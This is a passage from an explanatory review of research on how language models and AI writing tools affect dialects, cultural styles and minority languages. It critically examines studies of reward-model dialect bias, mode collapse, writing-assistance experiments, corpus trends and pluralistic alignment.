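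*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) shows why a confident description needs checking. Nine open models estimated where travelers would fly, choosing among 300 US airports. Each model's top choices settled quickly over repeated runs, but Llama models of different sizes named the same five top destinations in fewer than 13 percent of cases, so at least some of those stable answers must be wrong.

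### How reward models score a dialect

Typicality bias puts a form at a disadvantage because it is rare, but a reward model can also penalize a form directly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to convert all the texts from Standard American English into African American English (AAE), changing grammar and spelling. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the largest drop was 7 points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

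One example suggests how the conversion may have contributed. When a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in SAE, a reward model correctly scored the refusal above the answer "1234." In the AAE version, it scored "1234" higher. The conversion had introduced spellings such as "deh" for "the" into the refusal but left "1234" unchanged. The model may have scored the refusal lower because of its spelling, which would be unfair to dialect speakers but would not show that the model misinterpreted the request.

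All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to SAE answers than to their AAE conversions. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. Most of these texts were social media posts, whereas reward models normally score answers to requests. The clear preference for SAE therefore appeared only when software had converted the text to AAE.

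Mire and colleagues then checked whether the models rewarded answers in the user's own dialect. When the request was in AAE, every model still preferred an answer in SAE, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations, almost as strongly as when the request was in SAE. Training a language model on such scores would reward it for answering AAE speakers in SAE. This fits with the deployed chatbots that barely changed their dialect in response to AAE, though the unnatural conversions may exaggerate the reward here as well.

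One likely cause is that preference datasets contain little AAE. An automatic dialect classifier gave the datasets behind these reward models an average AAE score of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for real AAE texts.

A direct penalty in the formula for the tuned model divides a form's odds by the same factor however common the form is. If a reward model scores AAE lower than SAE by β, AAE's share falls from 10 percent to about 3.9 percent. If typicality bias also acts, with α equal to β, the share falls from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove either effect, because both come from the judgments themselves.

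### Models that are too varied

Tuned models are not always too narrow. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much, which they call over-dispersion. For example, if people split evenly between two options, two of their answers match half the time. If a model splits 90–10, two of its answers match 82 percent of the time, so the ratio is 1.64.

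Researchers tested four small models, two Gemma models from Google and two Qwen models from Alibaba, on two American surveys and the World Values Survey. Three of the models gave less varied answers than people did, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. These three did worst on the World Values Survey, the only one that covers many countries. The fourth model's answers were about as varied as people's. On programming problems, however, both Qwen models produced more varied solutions than people did, while both Gemma models produced less varied ones.

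The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10 percent of the human level for every model and survey. Fine-tuning on human programs also moved all four models closer to human variety, whether they had started above or below it. But small sets of examples could move a model further from human variety. The model that had started closest reached a ratio of 2.22 on one American survey before it recovered.

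Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety in Olmo 3 but restored it in Skobelev and colleagues' models. The training examples probably explain the difference, since Olmo 3 Think imitated two other models while Skobelev and colleagues' models imitated thousands of people. Repairing a model's treatment of a minority form this way would require enough examples from the people who use that form.

A model's answers can vary as much as a population's and still misrepresent its views. If 90 percent of the population holds one view and 10 percent another, a model that reverses the two shares has a perfect ratio of 1.

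### From lost variety to lost forms

Pretraining data largely determines whether a model can produce a form at all. If the base model never learned a dialect word, later training did not remove it, and asking for more answers will not produce it. The only remedy is to add the word to the training data. If the base model did learn the form, later training can make it rare by default but still available on request. OLMo 2 7B fits this pattern, since it used many AAE features when asked for AAE and almost none otherwise, but only the same test on its base model could show whether tuning caused the difference.

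Both kinds of data can also push a model toward the same forms, as with the American forms that Nayeem and Rafiei counted, so preference training is not needed to explain a model's American default.

General mode collapse does not by itself show that minority forms suffer most. Suppose a base model tells 100 different jokes, ten of them in a dialect, and the tuned model repeats only ten jokes, one of them in the dialect. The model has lost 90 percent of its jokes, but the dialect's share is still 10 percent. Now suppose only one of the 100 jokes was in the dialect, and tuning replaces it with a new joke in the standard language. The model's overall variety has hardly changed, but it no longer tells any jokes in the dialect.

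Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot identify which perspectives a model has lost, and they call for tests aimed at particular groups and cultures. A test for a dialect could give the checkpoint from each training stage the same set of requests, some neutral and some in the dialect, then count dialect features such as the habitual "be" in the responses.

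## Controlled experiments with people who use the models

Training can make a minority form rare in a model's output, but this displaces the form only if people adopt what the model produces. Researchers test whether they do by randomly assigning some people to work with a model and others to work without one.

### Indian and American writers

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one about a favorite food, one about a favorite public figure, one about a favorite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Thirty-six Indians and 29 Americans wrote with autocomplete, and the other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without it.

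The suggestions came from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Whenever a writer paused, it proposed up to ten words, which the writer could accept with the tab key or ignore by typing on. The researchers gave the model the topic but not the writer's country. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival, though it adapted once the text mentioned something Indian. Participants accepted about one suggestion in eight, but the model's words made up 53 percent of the average Indian text and 42 percent of the average American one.

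| Measure | Without AI | With AI | What the change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 | Greater similarity |
| Software's accuracy in telling Indian from American texts | 90.6% | 83.5% | Greater similarity |
| The same accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% | Greater similarity |
| Variety of words within a text | Indians differ from Americans | No significant difference | Indians moved to the American level |

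Most of these results show only that the two groups became more alike, which would also happen if Americans moved toward Indian style. The emails are the most striking case, because always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55 percent of those written with AI, but that test used only 118 emails.

To find the direction of the change, the researchers compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unaided ones. AI brought Indian texts closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. The Indian texts seem to have moved further, perhaps partly because the Indian participants accepted more of the model's text.

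Vocabulary variety gives clearer evidence of the direction of convergence, because it changed among Indian writers but not among American writers. Indian writers' texts became more like one another even as the vocabulary within each text became more varied. Corrected grammar does not explain the convergence, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

The statistics make the similarity results look more certain than they are. Agarwal and colleagues compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic and treated the thousands of resulting pairs as independent observations. Each text appears in at least 24 pairs, so one unusual writer can affect many of them.

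### Speed, festivals and famous people

The suggestions saved Indians and Americans similar amounts of time, although Americans gained more efficiency according to the study's abstract. Indians took an average of 180 seconds per text with AI and 278 without it, while Americans took 161 with it and 232 without. The difference between the two groups' savings was not statistically significant.

The unequal gain appears only when the researchers divide writing speed by the number of accepted suggestions. Writing speed includes the words people typed themselves, so accepting more suggestions tends to lower the result. Suppose one person writes 20 words a minute and accepts two suggestions, while another writes 24 and accepts four. The second person is faster but scores 6, while the first scores 10. The measure shows that Indian participants accepted more suggestions to save a similar amount of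 time, but not that each suggestion helped them less.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared how Indian participants described the same foods and festivals with and without AI. One person writing about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and honoring cows, while one writing with AI described lights, sweets, gifts and a general sense of warmth. A description of biryani, a spiced rice dish, written without AI mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while one written with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices." The researchers regard such phrases as an outsider's view of Indian food.

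These examples suggest how a text can keep an Indian subject and lose the details an Indian reader would recognize. But different people wrote the two versions, and the researchers did not report how many texts lost such details. In some of their examples, the AI-assisted text includes a cultural detail that the unaided one lacks. The AI-assisted text about Pongal, a harvest festival, for instance, explains that the festival honors the sun god.

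There is little evidence that the suggestions changed which subjects people chose. Three of the 36 Indians with AI chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 without it. Similar shares chose Christmas, 13.9 percent with AI and 12.5 percent without. The study also reports that the share choosing an Indian public figure fell from 54 percent without AI to 44 percent with it, but the 44 percent appears to be a counting error. The full list in the appendix shows that 23 of the 36 people with AI, or 64 percent, chose an Indian figure. The reported 44 percent corresponds to 16 of 36, and 16 is the number of different Indian figures on the list. With the corrected count, the share rises from 54 to 64 percent, but the groups are too small to show a real change in either direction.

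The Indian participants thus mostly chose their own subjects but took some of the wording from the model, much as Burtch's programmers chose their algorithms but took the number 42 from the model.

### Japanese and American emails

A more recent experiment tested whether people also adopt a style less direct than their own. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. Each wrote three emails in their own language to an imagined boss: one unaided, one with a direct AI draft available and one with an indirect draft. The indirect drafts contained more apologies and cautious requests. The researchers selected all the drafts from the output of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

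They then counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as "would it be possible to," per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of these markers than Americans did in the unaided emails. The table shows how each group's average changed with the drafts.

| Group | Change with the direct draft | Change with the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

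Both groups changed most when the draft was unlike their usual style, and Americans became much less direct when the draft was indirect. People therefore move toward whatever style the model supplies, which need not be American.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they don't match the user's culture. But the changes could be larger only because those drafts are further from the writer's usual style. On average, at least 85 percent of the words in each group's final emails came from the draft. Suppose two people each take nine-tenths of an email from a draft with 10 markers per 100 words and write the rest in their usual style. Someone who normally uses 4 would end up at 9.4, and someone who normally uses 9 would end up at 9.9. The first person's style changes six times as much, though both accepted the same share of the draft. Writers in Thejaswi and colleagues'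 model blend styles in the same way.

Japanese participants kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the indirect one (87 versus 90 percent). They seem to have noticed the mismatch but corrected little of it.

The drafts are not typical of what these models write. The researchers chose the scenarios and drafts with the largest contrast in style, and participants could not tell the model what they wanted. In the wider set of 54 drafts, those requested in Japanese had 10.5 markers per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for those requested in English. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese would therefore often get a less direct one than those used in the experiment.

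The analysis also excluded participants who did not request both drafts, which were optional. Ninety-seven percent of the Japanese participants requested both, but only 64 percent of the Americans did. Some Americans who declined said they wanted to sound genuine or did not trust AI with delicate matters. The experiment therefore measures the effect on people willing to use a draft, and the average effect on a whole workplace would be smaller.

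What people know about a model may also affect how much of its output they accept. Sakai and colleagues cite *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that giving people a simple overview of an assistant's biases makes them rely less on its suggestions.

### Better stories that are more alike

Experiments on creative work usually measure variety without tracking any particular cultural form. An influential early example is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers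 had access to AI.

Access to five ideas raised stories' ratings by 8.1 percent for novelty and 9 percent for usefulness. The usefulness rating included whether a story could become a publishable book. People who scored low on a separate creativity test benefited most, while ratings of the highest scorers' stories barely changed.

Yet the stories in both AI groups were more alike than the unaided stories. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. The AI-assisted stories also resembled the model's ideas more closely, which suggests that writers stayed close to the ideas they started from.

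Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the model while readers get a narrower range of stories. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that later studies of humorous captions and collaborative storytelling found the same pattern.

A combined analysis of 19 studies suggests that working with generative AI makes people's results slightly more similar. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) used 61 measurements of similarity to compare people who worked with and without AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen similarity score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group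 about 59 percent of the time. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results, did not explain the effect.

The effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem and weaker when they listed unusual uses for an object. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives improving public transportation as an example of a defined problem. People may rely more on a model's suggestions when they need a workable solution.

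The average also does not show what became more common. De Rooij and Biskjaer define homogenization as less variety in meaning, so their analysis could miss the loss of a dialect if the ideas stayed the same. The studies cover writing and visual art, but Dolan reports that they include too little work on music tools to support conclusions about music.

### When AI ideas add variety

Some experiments have found the opposite effect. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked 844 people from 48 countries for unusual uses of objects such as a tire. Before answering, participants saw and ranked example ideas. For some answers all the examples came from people, and for others the researchers mixed in a few or many ideas from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Each answer then became an example for later participants in the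 same condition, in chains of 20 answers.

Answers varied more when participants saw many AI ideas, though the answers were no more creative on average. Seeing only a few AI ideas had little effect. In the chains without AI, answers became more alike over time because people built on one another's ideas. AI ideas counteracted this because they came from outside the chain.

The comparison group largely explains the difference from Doshi and Hauser's result. Their unaided writers saw no one else's ideas, so AI gave a shared source of ideas to people who would otherwise have worked independently. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants already had one another's ideas as a shared source. AI may therefore reduce variety among people working alone but increase it in a group that has begun to converge.

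People also used the AI in different ways. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed participants AI ideas beside human ones and had them write their own answers. Participants could not paste in a finished draft or ask the model to develop an idea, so the experiment resembles reading AI text online more than writing with an assistant.

How varied the AI's ideas are also matters. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports an experiment similar to Doshi and Hauser's, but with story plots from several AI personas (characters that a model adopts). People offered one plot wrote stories that varied significantly more than those of people working alone. With five plots, the difference was similar but not statistically significant. The sample was smaller than Doshi and Hauser's, and the paper presents the result as a proof of concept.

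Both experiments show that a model can add variety if its suggestions differ enough from what people already have, but neither shows that this variety includes minority forms. AI ideas for using a tire could be new to a group and still come entirely from the dominant culture. Personas could help more if they drew on different storytelling traditions, but the model would have to know those traditions. GPT-4o mini's nearly identical plots for 236 countries show that naming a nationality may not be enough.

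### After the model is gone

If people write differently only while using an assistant, a minority form can return when they turn it off. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of using ChatGPT last after people stop. On the first day, 61 university students listed uses for an object and designed a product feature without help. For the next five days, 31 of them used ChatGPT with GPT-4 for similar tasks, while 30 continued alone. Everyone worked without AI on day 7, and on day 30 they listed uses for another object.

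ChatGPT improved the students' results while they used it, but this advantage mostly disappeared once they stopped. Some of the similarity between their answers seemed to remain. The table gives the average similarity on the object task.

| Day | No ChatGPT at any time | ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before use | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 5, during use | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 7, after use | 0.33 | 0.36 |
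| 30, after use | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the homogenization persists after students stop using ChatGPT, but the evidence is weak. The gap was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, though a lingering effect of five days' use would normally shrink over time. Day 30 also involved only one object, so a few students who happened to think alike could have produced much of the gap. Some students may also have used ChatGPT on their own between the two dates. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the effect can outlast use of the model, but they call this evidence preliminary, and Dolan notes that it comes from only a few studies.

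None of these tests tracked a cultural form over time. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask the Indian participants to write again without autocomplete, and Sakai and colleagues say they do not know whether repeated use would change how people write unaided. A direct test would have speakers of Indian English use an assistant for several months and then write to colleagues without it, while a comparison group wrote unaided throughout. Extending this test over years would be difficult because the comparison group would have to avoid both the AI tools now built into ordinary email programs and anything other people had written with them.

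## Observation of writing, music and minority languages in everyday use

Researchers can also look for lasting effects outside experiments by comparing what people published before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By several measures, writing has become more uniform since then. It is harder to establish how much of the change AI caused and whether minority forms lost more than others.

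### Stories, local news and abstracts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports three empirical studies covering seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. Zhivar Sourati, who led the project, also co-wrote the opinion article on the homogenization loop.

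Only part of the first study tracks writing over time. It covers 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, 379,583 articles from Patch, an American network of local news sites, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers about language and vision. The researchers scored each text's complexity and calculated the variance of the scores for each month to measure how widely the texts differed. They also used software that flags unusually predictable writing to estimate AI's share of the texts.

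| Texts | Variance before ChatGPT | At its release | Afterward | Did earlier AI use help predict variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear change | Fell | Yes |
| Patch articles | Rose slightly | Dropped sharply | Fell | No |
| Abstracts | Fell | No clear change | Fell almost three times as fast | Yes |

The last column reports a Granger test, which checks whether AI's share of texts in earlier months improves a forecast of variance based on past variance alone. A positive result is consistent with an effect of AI, but something else could have raised AI use first and reduced variance later. The Reddit result also rests on little data. The test used the previous 20 months of both series, so it estimated at least 40 coefficients from 63 usable months.

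At Patch, variance dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, before many contributors could have started using it. A change in the site's contributors or editing could explain the drop at least as well as AI. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards may have limited AI's effect there, although they chose Patch partly because it has few of them.

### Rewriting tests

The project's best-known result, a 21 to 50 percent fall in the variance of writing complexity, comes from a separate test. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Each rewrite had its original as a comparison, so changes in topic or fashion can't explain the fall.

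When Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, for example, the variance fell by half, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. Variance fell significantly in ten of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text in the main results, though one of these reductions was only about 18 percent, slightly outside the quoted range. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23 percent. Rewriting therefore usually narrows this aspect of style, but the effect depends on the model and the instruction.

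These tests also leave out the writer's judgment. The researchers kept every rewrite in full, whereas someone editing a story might reject half the changes. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the project, states that language models "are making writing styles more similar." The tests show that the models can do this, but the evidence that they have already changed published writing is only correlational.

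The other two studies used essays, social media posts, conversations and political speeches whose writers' personal characteristics were known. Software trained to predict these characteristics from the original texts did worse on the rewritten ones, by about six percentage points on average. It also more often misclassified their writers as older, male and politically liberal, which suggests that rewriting makes texts resemble the work of one kind of writer as well as making them less varied.

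Some of this apparent loss may come from the software, which had learned only from original texts and could have missed traits that the rewritten texts expressed in other words. Sourati and colleagues therefore also checked individual markers, but some of the associations they describe as lost barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant. The correlation between age and words about the future weakened more, from −0.09 to −0.04. None of the characteristics was a dialect, region or ethnic group, so these studies cannot show whether rewriting erases minority forms more than others.

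### Favorite words in 34 languages

Word counts can show whether published text is moving toward the word choices of AI models. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the real ones. In the English passages, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the model's overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and words for "innovative" in 18.

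Juzek then counted how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Their frequency rose by 15.1 percent on average, while comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, became 4.5 percent less frequent. Use of the overused words rose in 26 languages, including Romanian (89 percent), German (71 percent) and English (25.5 percent), and fell in the other eight, most sharply in Persian (33 percent) and Japanese (30 percent).

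GPT-4.1 mini came out after this period, but earlier GPT models favored similar words. The rankings for Google's Gemini matched GPT's much less closely (a correlation of 0.46), so part of the pattern is specific to one company's models.

The mix of news sources is a more serious problem. The collection consists of shuffled sentences without source labels. If it included more business news in later years, words such as "innovative" would become more common even if no journalist changed style. The comparison words account for general changes in the data, but not necessarily for a shift toward subjects in which AI-like words are more common.

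Many of these words were also rare in human news. "Captivated," for example, appeared in one human ending and 94 of the model's. Making a rare word common reflects the model's own tendency, like those of the AI agents in De Marzo and colleagues' study, rather than imitation of the dominant style. Juzek also points out that shared favorite concepts across many languages do not mean that the languages are becoming more alike overall.

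Spontaneous speech is better evidence than published text that people have changed their own habits, because new words in an article may come from sentences the journalist pasted in from a model. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, examined 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, which they screened to exclude scripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favors, such as "delve," "boast" and "meticulous," abruptly became more common after its release.

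They estimated the effect of the release with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of comparison series that approximates what would have happened otherwise. They also ran an experiment with 496 people, who picked up a chatbot's words during a short conversation and still used them after an unrelated task. Together, the two results make it likely that people learn some vocabulary from models, but they are not evidence that anyone gave up a dialect word in exchange.

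### Scientific English outside the United States

Scientific papers are a better test of movement toward a dominant form, because scientists around the world write in English. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that AI-assisted papers from other countries became more similar to American papers after ChatGPT's release, with no such trend beforehand. The increase was small, and average similarity was already above 0.8 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The increase remained after the researchers accounted for differences between countries, fields, journals and years.

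However, the American papers used for comparison were changing too. American scientists use the same models, so both groups may have moved toward the models' style. The study also used keywords to identify AI-assisted papers, and if those words also became common in American papers, they alone could have raised the similarity. Comparing new papers from other countries with American papers from before 2022 would show more clearly whether writing from those countries moved toward an existing American style.

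Cong and Zhu (2024), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, studied more than 627,000 papers and found that adoption varied by discipline, gender, native language and career stage. Authors who used ChatGPT shifted toward its style, while other authors' writing was more stable. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) reports that authors who acknowledge using ChatGPT for language editing come mainly from non-English-speaking countries. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, a minority form declines overall when the people who use it conform more than everyone else. ChatGPT users from non-English-speaking countries may be in that position, though many presumably want the help because it makes publishing in English easier.

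Liu Xia (2026), in *AI与人* ("AI and People"), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes another large study, which *Nature* covered in a September 2026 feature. The study analyzed more than 400,000 papers in Web of Science, a database of scientific publications. It found that after ChatGPT's release, authors each published more papers, and the papers became more similar in content and style.

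A change in topics could explain part of this similarity. Suppose scientists divide their papers equally among five topics, so that two random papers have a 20 percent chance of sharing a topic. If one topic grows to 60 percent of papers and the others shrink to 10 percent each, the chance doubles to 40 percent. The average pair of papers would then share more vocabulary even if every author wrote exactly as before. Many researchers began studying language models after 2022, so this problem particularly affects Sourati and colleagues' abstracts about language and vision.

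AI may contribute to the change in topics. A study of 41.3 million papers found that AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. But a narrower range of topics is a different loss from a narrower range of English styles, and a single similarity score can reflect both.

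Copyeditors, grammar checkers and translation software were standardizing scientific English long before chatbots. If an author replaces a human editor with ChatGPT, the published paper may contain more of the words ChatGPT overuses but be no more standard than if a human had edited it. Comparing drafts from before and after editing would help researchers measure what the model changed.

These corpus studies provide much more evidence about general similarity than about changes in any specific minority form. Complexity scores and lists of AI words cannot show whether Indian or Nigerian English is losing its distinctive features. To find out, researchers would have to count those features in texts by the same authors over several years.

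### Languages with little digital text

AI can also affect a minority language by not supporting it, because speakers then have to use another language to get help from it. Castillo Parra and Dawson report in *AI Is Rewriting the Internet. But in Whose Language?* that ChatGPT officially supports 59 of about 7,100 living languages. Dawson co-founded a coalition that campaigns for more languages online.

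The 59 languages are less than 1 percent of all languages, but the share of people who speak at least one of them is presumably far higher. A chatbot may also write in a language it does not officially support, or write a supported one poorly. *Yapay zeka çağında küçük diller dijital dünyanın dışında kalıyor*, an August 2026 report on small languages by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, cites a broader measure from UNESCO, which estimates that about 1,000 of more than 7,000 languages are adequately represented in digital form.

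The agency also reports that young people abandon languages that technology does not represent, but gives no figures. Schools, jobs and moves to cities also lead young people to switch languages, so the effect of AI would be hard to isolate.

Nicholas Evans, a linguist at the Australian National University, told the agency that five years of fieldwork in Papua New Guinea produced about 35,000 words of analyzed text, far too little to train a language model. Julia Sallabank, a linguist in London, said that many small languages have no standard spelling or comprehensive dictionary.

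The shortage also makes a small language especially vulnerable to machine-written text. Seventy machine-written encyclopedia articles of 500 words each would equal the text from those five years of fieldwork. If a developer then trained a model on both, half of the data would contain the earlier model's mistakes, and the model collapse described by theory could begin almost immediately. Adding 70 such articles to English training data would make no noticeable difference. The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of the health of a Wikipedia edition in a small language, and the share that fluent speakers wrote or checked would be more informative.

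Evans said that speech recognition could considerably speed up the transcription of recordings, which is among the most time-consuming parts of language fieldwork, provided that linguists and native speakers check the results. He also thinks AI could help teach people who did not learn their ancestral language at home. Anadolu Ajansı describes machine translation systems for more than 200 languages as another advance, though one that depends on cooperation with local communities.

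A model trained on local material has already helped with another cultural form, architecture. In *From remembering to shaping* (2026), people in virtual reality used an image generator to create heritage objects together from shared memories. A version the researchers fine-tuned on local architecture served them better than the general model. With it, participants could concentrate on their memories and stories instead of correcting errors of style. The study did not test whether such a tool helps keep an architectural tradition alive.

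A minority language can lose its distinctive features even as people produce more content in it. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) considers two possible effects of AI on Hakka, a Chinese language spoken in southern China, Taiwan and many other places. AI could help people produce more Hakka content without much loss of variety, or it could remove dialect words and other cultural markers while preserving the meaning.

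AI could increase the amount of writing in a minority language while reducing the use of its regional forms. Suppose Hakka speakers publish 1,000 texts a year, and half of them use a certain regional kinship term. With AI they publish 3,000, but only a tenth use the term. The number of texts with the term has fallen from 500 to 300, but a count of all Hakka texts would show only the increase.

### Music and art sold online

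Upload counts can also be a misleading measure of what music people hear. Suppose musicians upload 1,000 songs a month to a streaming service, 200 of them in a regional style. Users of AI generators then add another 1,000 songs, all of them pop. The regional style's share of uploads falls from 20 to 10 percent. If nobody plays the new songs, the musicians have lost no listeners. If the new songs take half of every style's plays, the musicians lose half their plays even though they write as many songs as before.

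Figures on AI uploads would therefore need to be matched with play counts by genre and region. Audits found that music generators do worse on some regional genres than on pop, which is one reason to expect the effects to vary by genre. But poor imitations could protect a genre if its listeners recognize them and choose human musicians.

If sellers offer AI images as Indigenous art, images with Indigenous motifs may become more common while Indigenous artists earn less. Younger people would then have less reason to learn the craft, and buyers might come to expect the generated version. Because a visual survey would at first find more of the form, sales by Indigenous artists and the number of people learning from them would be better indicators of displacement.

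### Globalization, new local culture and the avoidance of AI style

Some researchers doubt that AI will make culture uniform in the long run, including Alberto Acerbi, the cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento who led the simulations of S-shaped curves. As Liu Xia summarizes his position, globalization reduced diversity on some broad measures, such as the number of languages, but new cultures kept emerging on a smaller scale.

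According to this argument, culture resists too much sameness because people want to be distinctive. They may want this more when they fear that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's. Liu Xia reports that more and more people deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, which would be a form of anticonformity. A writer might choose a regional expression because a chatbot would not have suggested it.

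The history of "delve" offers some evidence that people resist the models' style. After the word became a well-known sign of AI writing, its use, which had been growing, fell. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* suggests this may be because people became aware of it or because newer models used it less. Only the first explanation would show resistance.

Avoidance also works only for words that people notice. Juzek cites research showing that other words favored by language models kept rising while the conspicuous ones declined. "Is" and "are," which are less common in AI-generated text, have also become less common in scientific abstracts, and few writers would think to add them back to sound human. A model's changes to politeness and sentence structure may also go unnoticed, especially by people writing in a second language.

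Other evidence is more favorable to Acerbi. Burtch found that programmers' code became more alike while their approaches to problems did not, and Juzek's AI words became less common in eight of the 34 languages. These results are hard to reconcile with a pull toward dominant styles that affects every kind of culture equally. But they do not show that local culture is growing, since the decline in the eight languages could come from changes in news sources.

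Models may also slow the spread of new culture. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) treats the effect of generative AI on cultural diversity as an open question, but suggests that models could preserve today's norms because they learn from existing culture and reproduce it worldwide. A new local expression would not be in a model's training data at first, so people would have to spread it without the model.

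The two sides also partly disagree about what counts as a loss. Suppose a country has ten dialects and loses four of them, while young people create six new styles of online slang. The country now has twelve varieties instead of ten, which fits Acerbi's view that culture keeps producing new forms. But the new styles do little for speakers of the four lost dialects, whose grandchildren may no longer understand their recordings.

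## Tests of pluralistic alignment methods

Developers can affect minority forms by changing what their models produce, by default and on request. Alignment means making AI systems follow human intentions and values. Standard methods such as RLHF train a model toward an average of many people's preferences, whereas pluralistic alignment tries to make it serve people who disagree with one another.

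### Three meanings of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three goals. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question, meaning any answer that substantial parts of the population would agree with or that has some evidence but no proof. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. A steerable model faithfully reflects a perspective, value or group that the user names. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

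Suppose 60 percent of the couples in a city marry in a church, 30 percent in a registry office and 10 percent in a Hindu ceremony. If 100 residents ask a model to "describe a wedding," each of the three goals requires a different set of replies.

| Goal | What the 100 replies contain | Replies that describe a Hindu wedding |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | All three kinds of wedding in every reply | 100 |
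| Steerable | The kind of wedding each user names | As many as users ask for |
| Distributional | 60 church, 30 registry office and 10 Hindu weddings | 10 |

Distributional pluralism corresponds to unbiased copying. Overton pluralism makes the rarest ceremony as visible as the most common one, but only if the rare ceremony counts as reasonable. If the developers counted a ceremony as reasonable only when at least 15 percent of the population supported it, the Hindu ceremony would appear in none of the replies. Steerable pluralism sets no rule for users who don't name a tradition, so a model could describe a church wedding to all of them and still be perfectly steerable.

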